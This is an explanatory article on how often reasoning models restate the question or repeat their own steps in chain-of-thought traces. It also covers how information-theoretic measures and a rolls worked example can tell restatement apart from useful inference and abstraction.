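# Restatement and repetition in chain-of-thought reasoning: when a step adds nothing

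## What is restatement in a chain of thought, and how common is it?

A chain of thought, or trace, is the text that a language model writes before its final answer. Developers have trained some models, known as reasoning models, to write a long trace for nearly every question. One of the most studied is DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model's traces averaged 1,388 tokens (words or pieces of words) on GSM8K, a test set of school arithmetic problems.

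A good part of chain-of-thought text contains nothing new. Many traces open by repeating the question, and later sentences often repeat the content of earlier ones. A step is a restatement if its content already appears in the question or an earlier step, even if the wording differs.

### How a model writes a trace

A language model writes one token at a time. It takes in the question and everything written so far, and computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary. The software that runs the model picks one token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. If x is the question and y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the trace, the probability of the whole trace is:

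P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Each sentence a model writes, whether new or repeated, becomes input for every later token, including those of the final answer. Once a model has copied out the question, its input contains the same facts twice, and the second copy is closer to the point where the model is writing. This can affect the answer. *Echoes as Anchors* (Hao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that putting such a copy back into failed traces corrected some of them.

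A step in a chain of thought may read like reasoning without helping to solve the problem. People read traces as reasoning partly because they look like a person's working on paper, and partly because models that write out steps solve more problems than models that answer at once, but neither fact shows that every sentence contributes. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1, by rewarding correct answers and a required format, and this reward did not depend on whether any particular sentence advanced the solution. Marjanović and colleagues also found cases where R1's final answer did not follow from its trace.

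### A worked example

A baker makes 48 rolls, sells three quarters of them in the morning and half of the rest in the afternoon. A model asked how many are left might write the following trace.

1. The baker makes 48 rolls, sells three quarters in the morning and half of the rest in the afternoon, and I need the number left.
2. A quarter remains after the morning, and half of that after the afternoon, so one eighth is left.
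3. 48 / 8 = 6 rolls.
4. So six rolls remain.
5. Check: 48 − 36 = 12, and 12 − 6 = 6.

Step 1 restates the question and step 4 restates step 3, which a reader can confirm by comparing them. It is harder to tell whether these steps are padding, meaning text that can be removed from a trace without lowering the chance of a correct answer. Finding out takes an experiment in which a researcher deletes the step, lets the model continue, and counts the correct answers over many attempts.

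A restatement isn't always padding, since a model might do worse on this problem without step 1. A step can also add new content without affecting the answer. Step 5, the check, contains two numbers that appear nowhere earlier, 36 and 12. Because the answer in this trace was already right, deleting the check would change nothing. But if step 2 had mistaken the three quarters sold for the part that remained, step 3 would have given 18 and the check would have exposed the error. This is why the definition uses a chance over many attempts rather than the result of one trace.

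A chain of thought can restate the question verbatim or paraphrase it. A program can find verbatim repetition by matching strings, but finding a paraphrase ("of 48 rolls, three in four went before noon…") takes a judgement about meaning. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) puts both in one category of sentence, "Problem Restatement", which covers paraphrases and summaries of the task and excludes recalled formulas, assumptions, expressions of doubt and solution steps.

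Step 4 repeats an earlier step of the trace itself. Step 5 is a re-derivation, which reaches an old conclusion by a new route, so not every check is repetition. Filler, such as a row of dots between steps 2 and 3 or a count from one to twenty, restates nothing because it has no bearing on rolls. The closest thing to filler in ordinary traces is a short interjection such as "Hmm" or "Wait". If the model wrote step 4 again and again and never reached an answer, the trace would contain a loop.

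### How often traces restate the question

Hao and colleagues looked for restatement of the question at the start of a trace, which they call "Echo of Prompt". They had GPT-4.1 mark examples where the opening repeated the question's meaning, then trained a small classifier that compares the question with the first 32 words of a trace. The classifier was about 91% accurate on unseen examples. On GSM8K, it found opening restatements in 71 to 86% of traces from three open reasoning models. These included 985 of 1,319 traces from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model that DeepSeek trained on R1's output. The classifier's 9% error rate could shift these figures by several percentage points, but not enough to make opening restatements rare.

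An annotated R1 trace in *Thoughtology* shows what this looks like. In the question, a robe takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and half that much white, and the task is to find the total. The trace opens by quoting the question in full. It then rephrases the facts, works out 3 bolts, and returns more than once to what "half that much" refers to, at one point quoting the question's whole first sentence again.

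Marjanović and colleagues treat this opening as the first of four stages in R1's traces. In this stage, which they call problem definition, the model reformulates the problem, typically ending with a sentence of the form "I need to find…". A long first attempt at a solution follows, then some number of reconsiderations, then a final decision. They annotated 100 traces from each of four tasks, including mathematics, grammatically confusing sentences and harmful requests. Total length differed greatly between tasks, but the problem definition was about the same length in all of them, so it made up a smaller share of the trace in tasks with longer traces.

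Counts by length bear this out. Li, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models*, collected 410,991 sentences that 15 models wrote on 100 competition-style mathematics problems. They sorted the sentences with a scheme that the mathematician and education researcher Alan Schoenfeld devised for people solving problems aloud. One of its categories, "Read", covers sentences that extract or restate what the problem gives and asks, without any inference. GPT-5 did the labelling, and it agreed with human annotators on 259 of the 289 sentences that they had marked "Read". The averages per problem for some of the models were:

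| Model | Tokens restating the question | All tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 321 | 9,250 | 3.5% |
| QwQ-32B | 378 | 12,504 | 3.0% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 415 | 9,957 | 4.2% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 372 | 12,931 | 2.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 182 | 2,649 | 6.9% |
| Phi-4 | 64 | 1,316 | 4.9% |
| GPT-4o | 59 | 690 | 8.5% |

Reasoning models spend far more tokens restating the question than ordinary models do, although restatement makes up a smaller share of their output. Phi-4-Reasoning spends more than six times as many as Phi-4, but the rest of its output has grown even more. Reasoning models use a few hundred tokens to restate a problem that GPT-4o restates in about 60, so they presumably return to the question along the way, as R1 did with the robe. Most of the restating still happens early. Li, Fan and colleagues found that "Read" sentences drop off sharply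 after the beginning.

On easy problems the share is probably much larger than 3%. The stretch that Hao and colleagues cut off as echo averaged about 219 tokens on GSM8K. In *TRACES*, Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues (2026) ran the same small Llama model on GSM8K problems and got traces of about 24 steps at 35 tokens each, or roughly 800 tokens. That would make the opening echo about a quarter of the trace. The estimate is rough because the two groups ran the model separately and on different GSM8K problems.

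*Thought Anchors* (2025) reports an even lower share, with sentences that parse or rephrase the problem making up 2.4% of the total. Another 20.1% are classified as recalling "facts, formulas, problem details". Some of these must repeat parts of the question in the middle of a solution, so 2.4% is best read as a minimum.

*TRACES* also gives some idea of what replaces restatement later in a trace. Belkhiter and colleagues stopped three open models after every step and made them answer, to find the first point at which the answer was correct. On average, it came within the first third of the steps. Restatements of the problem and recalled definitions made up a large share of the text before that point, but their share then fell as verification and concluding sentences took over. The labels are imprecise, though. The restatement category included some setting-up work, such as choosing coordinates,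 and two OpenAI models that labelled the same 1,000 steps reached an agreement score of only 0.60, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

### How often traces repeat their own steps

Once a trace contains results, a model can repeat those too. The broadest count is in *CoTJudger* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026), which gave 896 questions to 21 reasoning models and used GPT-5 to divide the traces into steps and label them. GPT-5 applied the label "Repetition-or-Clarification", for steps that reiterate earlier content or add something inconsequential to it, to 10 to 20% of steps in each of four fields: mathematics, programming, natural science and general reasoning.

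That is several times the share that goes to restating the question, but the two figures measure different things. One counts steps and the other counts tokens, and *CoTJudger* has a separate label for taking in the problem at the start. Its repetition label also covers more than literal repetition. In a published example, R1 adds up the first nine positive multiples of 5 in 21 steps, and GPT-5 marked five of them as repetition. One is "So sum is 225", the same kind of step as step 4 in the rolls trace. Another reworks 9/2 × 50 as 9 × 25, which is closer to a re-derivation, so some of the 10 to 20% is checking.

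Li, Shi and colleagues report a related measure for individual models. They draw each trace as a network of steps joined by arrows, and a step that has a duplicate gets an arrow back to itself. The share of these arrows was 15.0% for Qwen3-Max, 14.9% for Kimi-K2-Thinking, 11.2% for DeepSeek-R1, 9.8% for DeepSeek-V3.2, 8.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 5.0% for Gemini 3 Pro and 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The newest of these models date from late 2025.

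The low figures for the Gemini models may understate how much they repeat. Belkhiter and colleagues point out that many developers of closed models show users a summary of the trace and hide the original. In the *CoTJudger* data, Gemini 2.5 Flash used 5,147 tokens for about 13 steps, or almost 400 tokens per step, compared with 29 for R1. Most likely, the token count comes from the full trace and the step count from a summary, which would omit most of the repetition.

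Open models allow a fairer comparison, and Marjanović and colleagues later applied their analysis to two newer ones. Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507 wrote traces that had the same stages as R1's and consisted mostly of reconsideration. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b wrote much shorter traces that largely lacked the cycles of re-checking, so a reasoning model does not have to write the way R1 does.

R1's reasoning traces tend to return to assumptions they have already examined, a pattern called rumination. One problem from MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, is to count the ways eight people can sit at a round table if three of them must sit together. The trace reaches the correct answer, 720, early on, but then fixes one person's seat and gets 240. In its thirteenth cycle, it computes 240 again and returns to the question of which answer is correct.

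The team measured repetition as the proportion of five-word sequences in a trace that occur more than once. This proportion rose with the difficulty of the problem, while the variety of words fell. The measure is objective and easy to compute, but it misses paraphrase. It also misses a single copy of the question, because it only counts repetition within the trace. Longer texts reuse more phrases by chance, and harder problems tend to get longer traces, so some of the rise may come from length alone.

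### Restatement in reasoning about code

Language models produced all of these labels, and people checked them to varying degrees. For *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs*, Xue, Uddin and Wang (2025) recruited 21 people to judge the steps instead. They gave six reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 100 programming tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark and collected 3,772 steps. From the judgements they built a taxonomy of reasoning problems whose three main branches are incomplete reasoning, inefficient reasoning and faulty logic.

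The taxonomy classes restatement as redundancy, a category of inefficiency with two parts. The first is restating information from the task description. The second, which does not appear in the rolls trace, is the "redundant structural walkthrough", in which the model describes again a plan or structure it has already laid out. In one task, a program had to download and extract a ZIP file, with set error messages for each kind of failure. The model dealt with the failures one by one, then used its eleventh and last step to go over the order of the error handling again. A neighbouring category, overthinking, includes "self-debate", in which the model keeps returning to the same options without new grounds for choosing. It made up 8.33% of the problems in R1's reasoning.

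Redundancy accounted for 23.33% of the problems that the annotators found, second only to failure to handle edge cases, at 32.17%. Two Gemini models produced more than half of the redundant cases. These figures are shares of faults, so they don't measure how much of the text is redundant. The annotators also marked each step as essential or not. The average share of essential steps ranged from 80% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 97% for o3-mini, so on average 3 to 20% of a model's steps seemed dispensable to a human reader, because of repetition or other faults such as needless detail.

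Those shares probably make the models look better than they would in ordinary use. Xue and colleagues found raw traces too long and hard to read for human evaluation, so they prompted every model to write its reasoning in numbered steps. This produced about six steps per task, while a reasoning model can write hundreds without that prompt.

The annotators also evidently allowed a model to state the task once before they counted repetition against it. In a worked example of the marking scheme, a first step that takes in the requirements counts as essential. Another task asks for random strings until one fits a pattern, and its trace has nine steps. The annotators did not flag the first step, which restates the requirement. They flagged step 7, which sums up the structure, and step 9, which goes through the task's example again, but not step 8, which repeats the required imports. They judged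 the purpose of the first restatement by reading it, and did not test whether deleting it made the code worse.

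## Can a reasoning step add information that the question did not contain?

In a mathematics problem, a reasoning step adds no information in the standard sense of the word. The question already determines the answer, and the model writes its trace from the question, so a reader with unlimited computing power learns nothing about the answer from the trace. This is true whether the step is a brilliant derivation or a copied sentence. Distinguishing the two requires a definition of information that accounts for how much computation the reader can do.

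### Why a trace carries no Shannon information about the answer

Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in 1948, measured information as a reduction in uncertainty. The uncertainty, or entropy, of an unknown Y is

H(Y) = −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y)

in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and something already known has an entropy of 0. If a reader has the question Q, the information that a trace C adds about the correct answer A is the uncertainty left by the question alone minus the uncertainty left by the question and trace together:

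I(A; C | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, C)

If the problem has one correct answer that follows from the question, an ideal reader can work it out from the question alone, so H(A | Q) = 0. Entropy is never negative, and extra text cannot raise it on average, so H(A | Q, C) is also 0. The difference between the two, which is the information the reasoning C adds about the answer A, is therefore 0.

The result also holds when the question leaves the answer open. A model computes its trace from the question and from the random numbers that the software uses to pick tokens. Suppose those random numbers have nothing to do with the correct answer. Then for a given question, a trace is equally likely whatever the correct answer is:

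P(c | q, a) = P(c | q)

Bayes' rule then gives

P(a | q, c) = P(a | q) × P(c | q, a) / P(c | q) = P(a | q)

Reading the trace doesn't change the probability of any answer, so I(A; C | Q) = 0. By a closely related theorem, the data processing inequality, processing data cannot increase the information they carry about something else. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) derives it for a language model, showing that the output can't contain more information about the truth than the model's internal result, which can't contain more than the input.

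Xu and Yu (2026), in *Probe Before You Preach*, apply the argument to teaching. Suppose a pupil writes that (−2)² = −4. The pupil may have read the expression as −(2²) or multiplied −2 by 2, and both mistakes give −4. A model can write at length about this answer without getting closer to identifying the mistake. It needs new information from the pupil, such as their answer to (−3)², which would be −9 with the first mistake and −6 with the second.

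The zero applies only to the correct answer. A model's own answer often does depend on its trace, since an early slip can lead it to 18 rolls instead of 6. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues, 2026) proves that a model can become more certain of its answer as a trace grows without giving more probability to the correct one. In tests on sixteen open models, certainty and the probability of the correct answer were not reliably correlated in models trained only to predict text. The correlation was stronger in models with further training, though less so on problems that were too hard for the model.

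### Information that a limited reader can use

Human and machine readers have limited computing power. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) starts with the example of intercepted, encrypted messages. These contain plenty of information about the enemy's plans in Shannon's sense, because a reader with unlimited computing power could decrypt them. They are nearly useless to anyone else until someone supplies the decrypted text.

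Their measure, V-information, replaces the ideal reader with a set V of predictors that the reader is able to use. Each predictor f takes in some text x, or no text (∅), and gives a probability f[x](y) to each possible value y. The remaining uncertainty is the average surprise of the best predictor in the set:

H_V(Y | X) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[x](y)

V-information is the amount by which seeing X lowers it:

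I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible predictor, this is Shannon's mutual information. With a smaller V, computation can increase it, as decryption does.

Processing can increase V-information, which Xu, Zhao and colleagues describe as a violation of the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) disagrees because processing only makes existing information more usable. The dispute is mostly about wording, since the inequality is a theorem about Shannon information, and V-information is a different quantity that does not obey it.

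Someone reading a trace already has the question, so the measure has to take that into account. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, supply the version for this, which they developed to study the internal layers of language models. For a step S it reads:

I_V(S → A | Q) = H_V(A | Q) − H_V(A | Q, S)

The condition on Q means that a copy of the question scores only if a second copy helps the reader. Without that condition, the copy would score as well as the question itself, because it contains the same facts.

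These quantities are averages over many problems. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, define a version for single examples, pointwise V-information. They train one copy of a model to predict labels from the inputs (g′) and another to predict them from an empty input (g), then compare the probabilities that the two give to the correct label:

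PVI(x → y) = log₂ g′[x](y) − log₂ g[∅](y)

The information a reasoning step adds can be measured as the reader's log-probability for the right answer given the question and the step, minus the log-probability given the question alone. The average over examples cannot be negative, but the value for one example is negative when the step makes the right answer look less likely.

#### A worked case: factoring 8,051

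Suppose the question asks for the smaller prime factor of 8,051. The number determines the answer, 83, because 8,051 = 83 × 97 and both factors are prime. An ideal reader already knows the answer from the question, so no reasoning step can give it new information.

Now take a reader who knows the primes but has time for only one multiplication. The smaller factor must be below the square root of 8,051, which is just under 90. There are 24 primes in that range, and the reader can rule out 2, 3 and 5 at a glance. That leaves 21 candidates, so if the reader treats them as equally likely, 83 starts with a probability of 1/21. Different steps would then have different effects:

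| Step the reader sees | Probability given to 83 afterwards | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|
| "I need the smaller prime factor of 8,051." | 1/21 | 0 |
| "8,051² = 64,818,601." | 1/21 | 0 |
| "It is not 7, 11 or 13." | 1/18 | 0.2 |
| "83 × 97 = 8,051." | 1 | 4.4 |
| "7 divides 8,051." (false, but the reader mostly believes it) | 1/1,000 | −5.6 |

The first step is a restatement. The second is new and correct but scores no higher, because V-information measures only usefulness.

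The fourth step helps because multiplying is much easier than factoring. Xu, Zhao and colleagues point out that modern cryptography rests on functions like this, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Unlike Shannon's measure, V-information reflects this asymmetry. The two factors give a reader with limited computing power far more usable information about their product than the product gives about the factors.

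However, such a reader cannot be defined from a single numerical answer. If V included the predictor "always answer 83", that predictor would be perfect on this problem and no step could improve on it. The reader has to be a predictor fitted to many problems, so the score also depends on the set of problems. Ethayarajh and colleagues give the example of the review "That was great!", which would score differently among film reviews than among restaurant reviews, even with the same model.

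A model does only a limited amount of computation for each token, but it can use the tokens it has already written. A survey, *Opening the Black Box* (2026), describes models as using these tokens as external memory for intermediate results. For example, a model that can't factor 8,051 in a single step may still be able to test one prime after another in writing. Once it has written "83 × 97 = 8,051", later steps can use that result. The step gives the model usable information, even though it adds none for an ideal reader, who could work out the factors from the question alone.

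The same reasoning applies to restatement. The zero in the first row of the table applies to a reader who took in the question fully the first time. If a model makes poor use of a long question on first reading, a second copy could raise the probability of the correct answer and so have positive V-information. Experiments are needed to test whether this happens in practice.

### Short descriptions and long derivations

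A second approach looks at how much work it takes to produce a piece of text. It starts from Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that prints a given string and then stops. If the program also receives an input x, the definition is

K(y | x) = the smallest |p| such that program p, given x, outputs y

where |p| is the length of the program. The choice of programming language changes the result by at most a fixed amount. A million zeros have a low Kolmogorov complexity, because a short loop prints them. A million coin tosses almost always need a program about as long as the list itself.

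Measuring new information by the length of the shortest program that can produce a text from the question has the same problem as Shannon's measure. A very short program can copy the question, and a fairly short one can carry out a standard method of solution, however long the method takes to run. Both a restatement and a worked solution would therefore count as adding little, while random digits would count as adding the most.

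Running time is what separates the copy from the derivation. In 1988 the physicist Charles Bennett defined logical depth, which is the time that a near-shortest program needs to produce its output. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Time-for-Accuracy*, apply a conditional version to chains of thought:

LD_δ(y | x) = the smallest t such that some program p with |p| ≤ K(y | x) + δ turns x into y within t steps

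The small allowance δ lets in programs slightly longer than the shortest. Without any limit on length, a program that stored y and printed it would make every y look shallow. In *What increases when a self organizing system organizes itself* (2012), Bennett explains that if the shortest program is the most plausible explanation of an object, that program's running time is the number of steps in the object's most plausible history. A copied question has a short history, and so do random digits, since a program can only list them. The result of a long calculation has a long history despite its short description.

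Factoring illustrates this only with larger numbers. For 8,051, the program "print 83" is at least as short as any program that searches for factors, and it runs immediately, so the answer counts as shallow. For the product of two 300-digit primes, a program that stores one of the primes needs about 1,000 bits for its digits. A simple search program can be much shorter, but it would take impractically long to run, and no publicly known method is fast on ordinary computers.

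Wang, Zhang and colleagues face the same difficulty because their test problems have short answers. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, to add lists of whole numbers between −9 and 9. The sum of 32 such numbers fits in 10 bits, so a program that stores it is very short. To connect the theory to the experiment, they assume that a model uses a general procedure rather than stored answers to individual problems. This assumption is reasonable for random lists, but the link to logical depth depends on it.

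The researchers tested the model on 500 lists of each length, comparing answering at once with writing a running total after each number. With four numbers, the model was right 34.4% of the time without the running totals and 100% of the time with them. With 32 numbers, it was right 1.2% of the time without them and 57.6% with them. Many of the remaining failures occurred when the model didn't write all the running totals. When it did, it was right 78.5% of the time. The researchers then took 288 of the longest lists that the model had solved by writing every running total. When they showed it only the first four totals and made it answer without writing any more, it got all 288 wrong.

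Every running total follows from the question, so none of them adds Shannon information about the sum. But each total reduces the remaining work, and after the 31st only one addition is left. More generally, a step can be considered useful if the answer has less logical depth given the question and the step than given the question alone. By this test, "83 × 97 = 8,051" is a useful step, while squaring 8,051 is not. No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity or logical depth for arbitrary text, so nobody can use them directly to score real traces.

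### An information measure with a time limit

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) combines description length with a limit on computing time. AlphaZero, a program that learned to play board games at a superhuman level from the rules alone, partly motivated the work. It would have learned almost nothing by Shannon's and Kolmogorov's measures, because the rules and the training method have a short description.

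For data X and a time limit T, they look for the program P that describes the data most briefly, counting both the program and whatever it fails to predict:

|P| + the average of log₂ (1 / P(X))

Only programs that run within the time limit count. The length of the best program is the data's "epiplexity", which measures the structure that an observer with that much time can find. The second term is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what remains unpredictable to that observer.

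Pseudorandom number generators show why the time limit matters. These programs stretch a short random seed of k bits into a much longer string of n bits. The string has only k bits of Shannon entropy, because the seed determines all of it. But if the generator is secure, the string has almost n bits of unpredictability and almost no structure for an observer who lacks the seed and has a realistic time limit. Highly repetitive text is low in both unpredictability and structure.

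V-information measures how much a text helps a reader predict a chosen target, such as an answer. Epiplexity, which Finzi and colleagues developed for selecting training data, needs no such target. It supports the general argument that computation can add information for an observer with limited computing power, but it scores whole datasets, so it doesn't provide a way to grade a single reasoning step.

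### Steps that recall facts

Unlike an arithmetic problem, a factual question such as "What is the name of the 10th King of Nepal?" does not contain its answer, and no amount of calculation will extract it. A model can answer because training stored facts in its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The trace therefore depends on the weights as well as the question. A person who has the question but not the facts can learn something from the trace, even in Shannon's sense, although an ideal reader with access to both the question and the weights still learns nothing.

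The model's weights also hold information, but the model can't always recall it. According to *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), a model may have stored a fact that it can't recall from the question alone, and writing out related details can help. As in factoring, the model has the information it needs, but not in usable form.

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Thinking to Recall* with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They used another language model to extract the facts mentioned in Gemini's reasoning traces, then removed restatements of the question and statements that revealed the answer. When they gave Gemini the remaining facts with its reasoning switched off, it recalled more correct answers than it did with meaningless text of similar length.

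In the Nepal example, the model wrongly answered Jitari Malla when it did not reason. Its full trace listed ten kings. When given the list without the statement that identified the tenth, it correctly answered Birendra. When meaningless text replaced the list, it named the seventh king.

Recalled facts can also be false. On one set of factual questions, 41.4% of traces with only correct facts led to a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of traces with at least one false fact. On another set, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Hard questions probably produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, so Gekhman and colleagues also compared traces for the same question. The gap remained, though it is still a correlation.

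An earlier finding appears to extend the point to reasoning in general. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Better Chain-of-Thought*, tested four open models on nine datasets and concluded that traces help more when they supply information that the question lacks. They scored each trace by how much the question reduces uncertainty about its words:

IG(C, Q) = H(C) − H(C | Q)

A high score means that the trace draws heavily on the question. Chain of thought improved accuracy most in mathematics, which had the lowest scores, and least on commonsense questions, which had the highest.

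The score measures how far the question makes the wording of the trace predictable. It doesn't measure recalled facts or usefulness, and its formula doesn't include the correct answer. A restatement should correctly score high, because the question makes its words easy to guess. But a row of dots would score close to zero, which is supposed to indicate extra information, because the dots are about as predictable with the question as without it. In mathematics, the extra content is more likely to be calculated results than recalled facts. Li, Cao and colleagues also found that chain of thought helps more on harder problems and that their mathematics datasets had more of these, so difficulty could explain part of the pattern.

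### Why a measure has to name its reader

Whether a step adds information depends on what the reader already knows. For example, a reader who knows that a² − b² = (a − b)(a + b) can immediately get the factors 83 and 97 from the step "8,051 = 90² − 7²", but a reader who doesn't know this gets almost nothing from it. For a reader who has already factored 8,051, both this step and "83 × 97 = 8,051" are redundant.

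The choice of reader matters more for some tasks than for others. Ethayarajh and colleagues compared the pointwise scores that different language models gave to the same examples. The correlations between models were above 0.80 for judging whether one sentence follows from another, but only between 0.40 and 0.65 for judging whether a sentence is grammatical. One model's score can therefore be a poor guide to another's. The figures themselves don't carry over to reasoning traces, because they come from short texts and small models from around 2020.

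Some measures of information gain depend on a particular model in practice, even though their formulas don't mention one. *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory* (Ton, Taufiq and Liu, 2024) defines the information gain of a step as Shannon mutual information, but estimates it with a separate model trained to predict the answer from a partial trace. If the partial trace includes a mathematics question in full, the true Shannon value is zero at every step. A positive estimate therefore reflects how the step helps that particular model predict the answer.

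Even when a step helps a particular model, it may be unclear why. Gekhman and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash when the chemist Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. Without reasoning, it incorrectly answered 2019. With reasoning, it correctly answered 2018, although its trace did little more than restate the question and plan a web search that it could not run. Repeating "Let me think." to about the same length also led to the right year, but using the phrase once did not. The restatement may therefore have helped only by giving the model more tokens to compute over. One question can't settle this, but it shows why testing whether a step's content helps requires a comparison with meaningless text of the same length.

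## How can a restatement be told from an abstraction?

Steps 1 and 2 of the rolls trace both describe the baker's sales, and both follow from the question. Step 1 copies the question, while step 2 reduces the two sales to one fraction, an eighth, which is the only fact about them needed for the answer. Step 2 is therefore an abstraction, meaning a step that keeps what the answer depends on, drops the rest and would hold for other questions of the same form.

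A step can add something new without being an abstraction. Step 3, which divides 48 by 8, is an ordinary inference because its new result applies only to this problem. Sorting the steps takes several tests, since each of the four below misclassifies some of them.

### Four tests on the rolls trace

The simplest test is overlap, or how much of a step's wording comes from earlier text. Nearly every word of step 1 comes from the question. But step 4, "So six rolls remain", shares only the word "rolls" with step 3, because it spells out the number. A string-matching program would wrongly count it as new.

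Different steps can also be mistaken for restatements, since "48 / 8 = 6" and "48 / 6 = 8" look almost identical but are different statements. Pan, Yu and colleagues (2026) guarded against this in *ChainPrune* by merging similar steps from several traces only if swapping one step for the other barely raised the model's uncertainty about the words of the trace.

Entailment depends on meaning rather than wording. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. A paraphrase and its source entail each other, but an inference does not entail the source it follows from. Step 1 and the question entail each other. The question also entails that one eighth of the rolls are left, but the question can't be recovered from that fraction. The fraction leaves out the 48, and a baker who sold half the rolls and then three quarters of the rest would also have one eighth left.

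This test has two weaknesses. First, a partial copy looks like an inference, because a step such as "The baker makes 48 rolls" follows from the question without entailing all of it. Comparing each step with the particular clause it came from fixes this. Step 4 and the result of step 3, for example, then entail each other. Second, 48 / 8 = 6 is true whatever the baker does, so in strict logic it follows from any text. In practice, "follows" has to mean that a reader can see the step from the text without further working, which again depends on the reader.

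*Stop When Reasoning Converges* (Min, Vaccarino and colleagues, 2026) tested an entailment-style judge in a system that ends a trace once its steps become repetitive. The system's standard version detects repetition with a small model trained to score how similar two steps are. It raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points compared with full traces, averaged over two open models and five sets of test questions. When the entailment-style judge replaced the small model, accuracy fell by 1.1 points if the judge was given four examples and by 3.8 points if it was trained on 10,000.

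This is only weak evidence against the entailment test. The judges were very small models that gave a single yes-or-no verdict on redundancy instead of checking entailment in each direction. The similarity model had also trained on about 700,000 examples.

For the transfer test, change the names and numbers. Suppose a florist cuts 80 tulips and sells the same fractions of them. Step 1 is now false and step 3 no longer gives the answer, but step 2 still holds word for word. If the fractions change too, step 2 fails as well, and only a more general statement survives:

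fraction left = (1 − a) × (1 − b)

where a is the fraction sold in the morning and b the fraction of the rest sold in the afternoon. Abstraction therefore comes in degrees, and the result of the test depends on what the tester changes. It also lets through empty remarks. "Let me work through this carefully" survives any change of names and numbers because it has no content that could become false.

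The substitution test catches those remarks. It hides the source, keeps the step, and checks whether a reader can still solve the problem from less text. A reader can solve it from step 1, which contains the whole question, but step 1 saves no text. For step 2, the test hides the description of the sales, and a reader who sees only "48 rolls, one eighth left" can still finish the problem. A reader can also answer from steps 3, 4 and 5, but only because they contain the answer, 6. The test therefore needs a rule against giving the answer away.

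| Step | Copied wording | Entailment | Holds for 80 tulips? | Can replace its source? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Repeats the question | Nearly all | Both ways | No | Yes, but saves no text | Restatement |
| 2. One eighth is left | Some | One way | Yes | Yes, together with the 48 | Abstraction |
| 3. 48 / 8 = 6 | Little | One way | No | Only by giving the answer | Inference |
| 4. Six rolls remain | Little | Both ways, with the result of step 3 | No | Only by giving the answer | Restatement |
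| 5. Check by subtraction | Some numbers | One way | No, though the method does | Only by giving the answer | Re-derivation |

### The information bottleneck

The substitution test rests on an idea that Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek set out in 1999 as the information bottleneck. They looked for a compressed version of some data that keeps what is useful for predicting something else. If X is the question, Y the answer and T a shorter version of the question, the best T is the one that minimises

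I(X; T) − β × I(T; Y)

Here I is Shannon's mutual information. The first term penalizes all the information T retains about the question, relevant or not. The second rewards the information T provides about the answer, and β sets the weight of each bit of it.

Take a set of questions like the one about the rolls. The seller has one of eight trades (3 bits). The number of items is one of the 16 multiples of 8 from 8 to 128 (4 bits). The sales follow one of four patterns (2 bits), two of which leave an eighth of the items and two a quarter. If all these choices are independent and equally likely, the question contains 9 bits. The answer has an entropy of 4.5 bits, since some answers can arise in two ways. With β set to 2, and lower scores being better, the possible versions compare as follows:

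| What T keeps | I(X; T) | I(T; Y) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seller's trade | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| The whole question | 9 | 4.5 | 0 |
| The fraction left | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| The number of items and the fraction left | 5 | 4.5 | −4 |
| The answer | 4.5 | 4.5 | −4.5 |

The number of items and the fraction left predict the answer as well as the whole question does, but take little more than half as many bits to encode. The fraction alone provides only half a bit of information about the answer, so step 2 also needs the 48.

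The answer itself gets the best score, as it would for any set of questions that determine their answers. Like Shannon's measure, the formula doesn't account for computation, so it can't define abstraction in a trace without a further condition, such as that the step not reveal the answer or that the same step be useful for several questions.

### Where the tests disagree

Someone might write the rolls problem as an equation:

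rolls left = 48 × (1 − 3/4) × (1 − 1/2)

The equation contains the same facts as the question, except for the baker and the times of day, so it is a restatement by the entailment test. By the other three tests it is an abstraction, because its wording is new, its form also fits the tulip problem, and a reader can solve the problem from it without the original text. The equation adds nothing for an ideal reader, but it leaves a limited reader with only arithmetic to do.

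The tests conflict in a different way when a step selects the relevant facts. Suppose the question also gave the price of a roll. A step that listed the 48 and the two fractions but left out the price would copy almost all its words from the question and fail the transfer test. But it would pass the substitution test, because deciding that the price doesn't matter is part of solving the problem.

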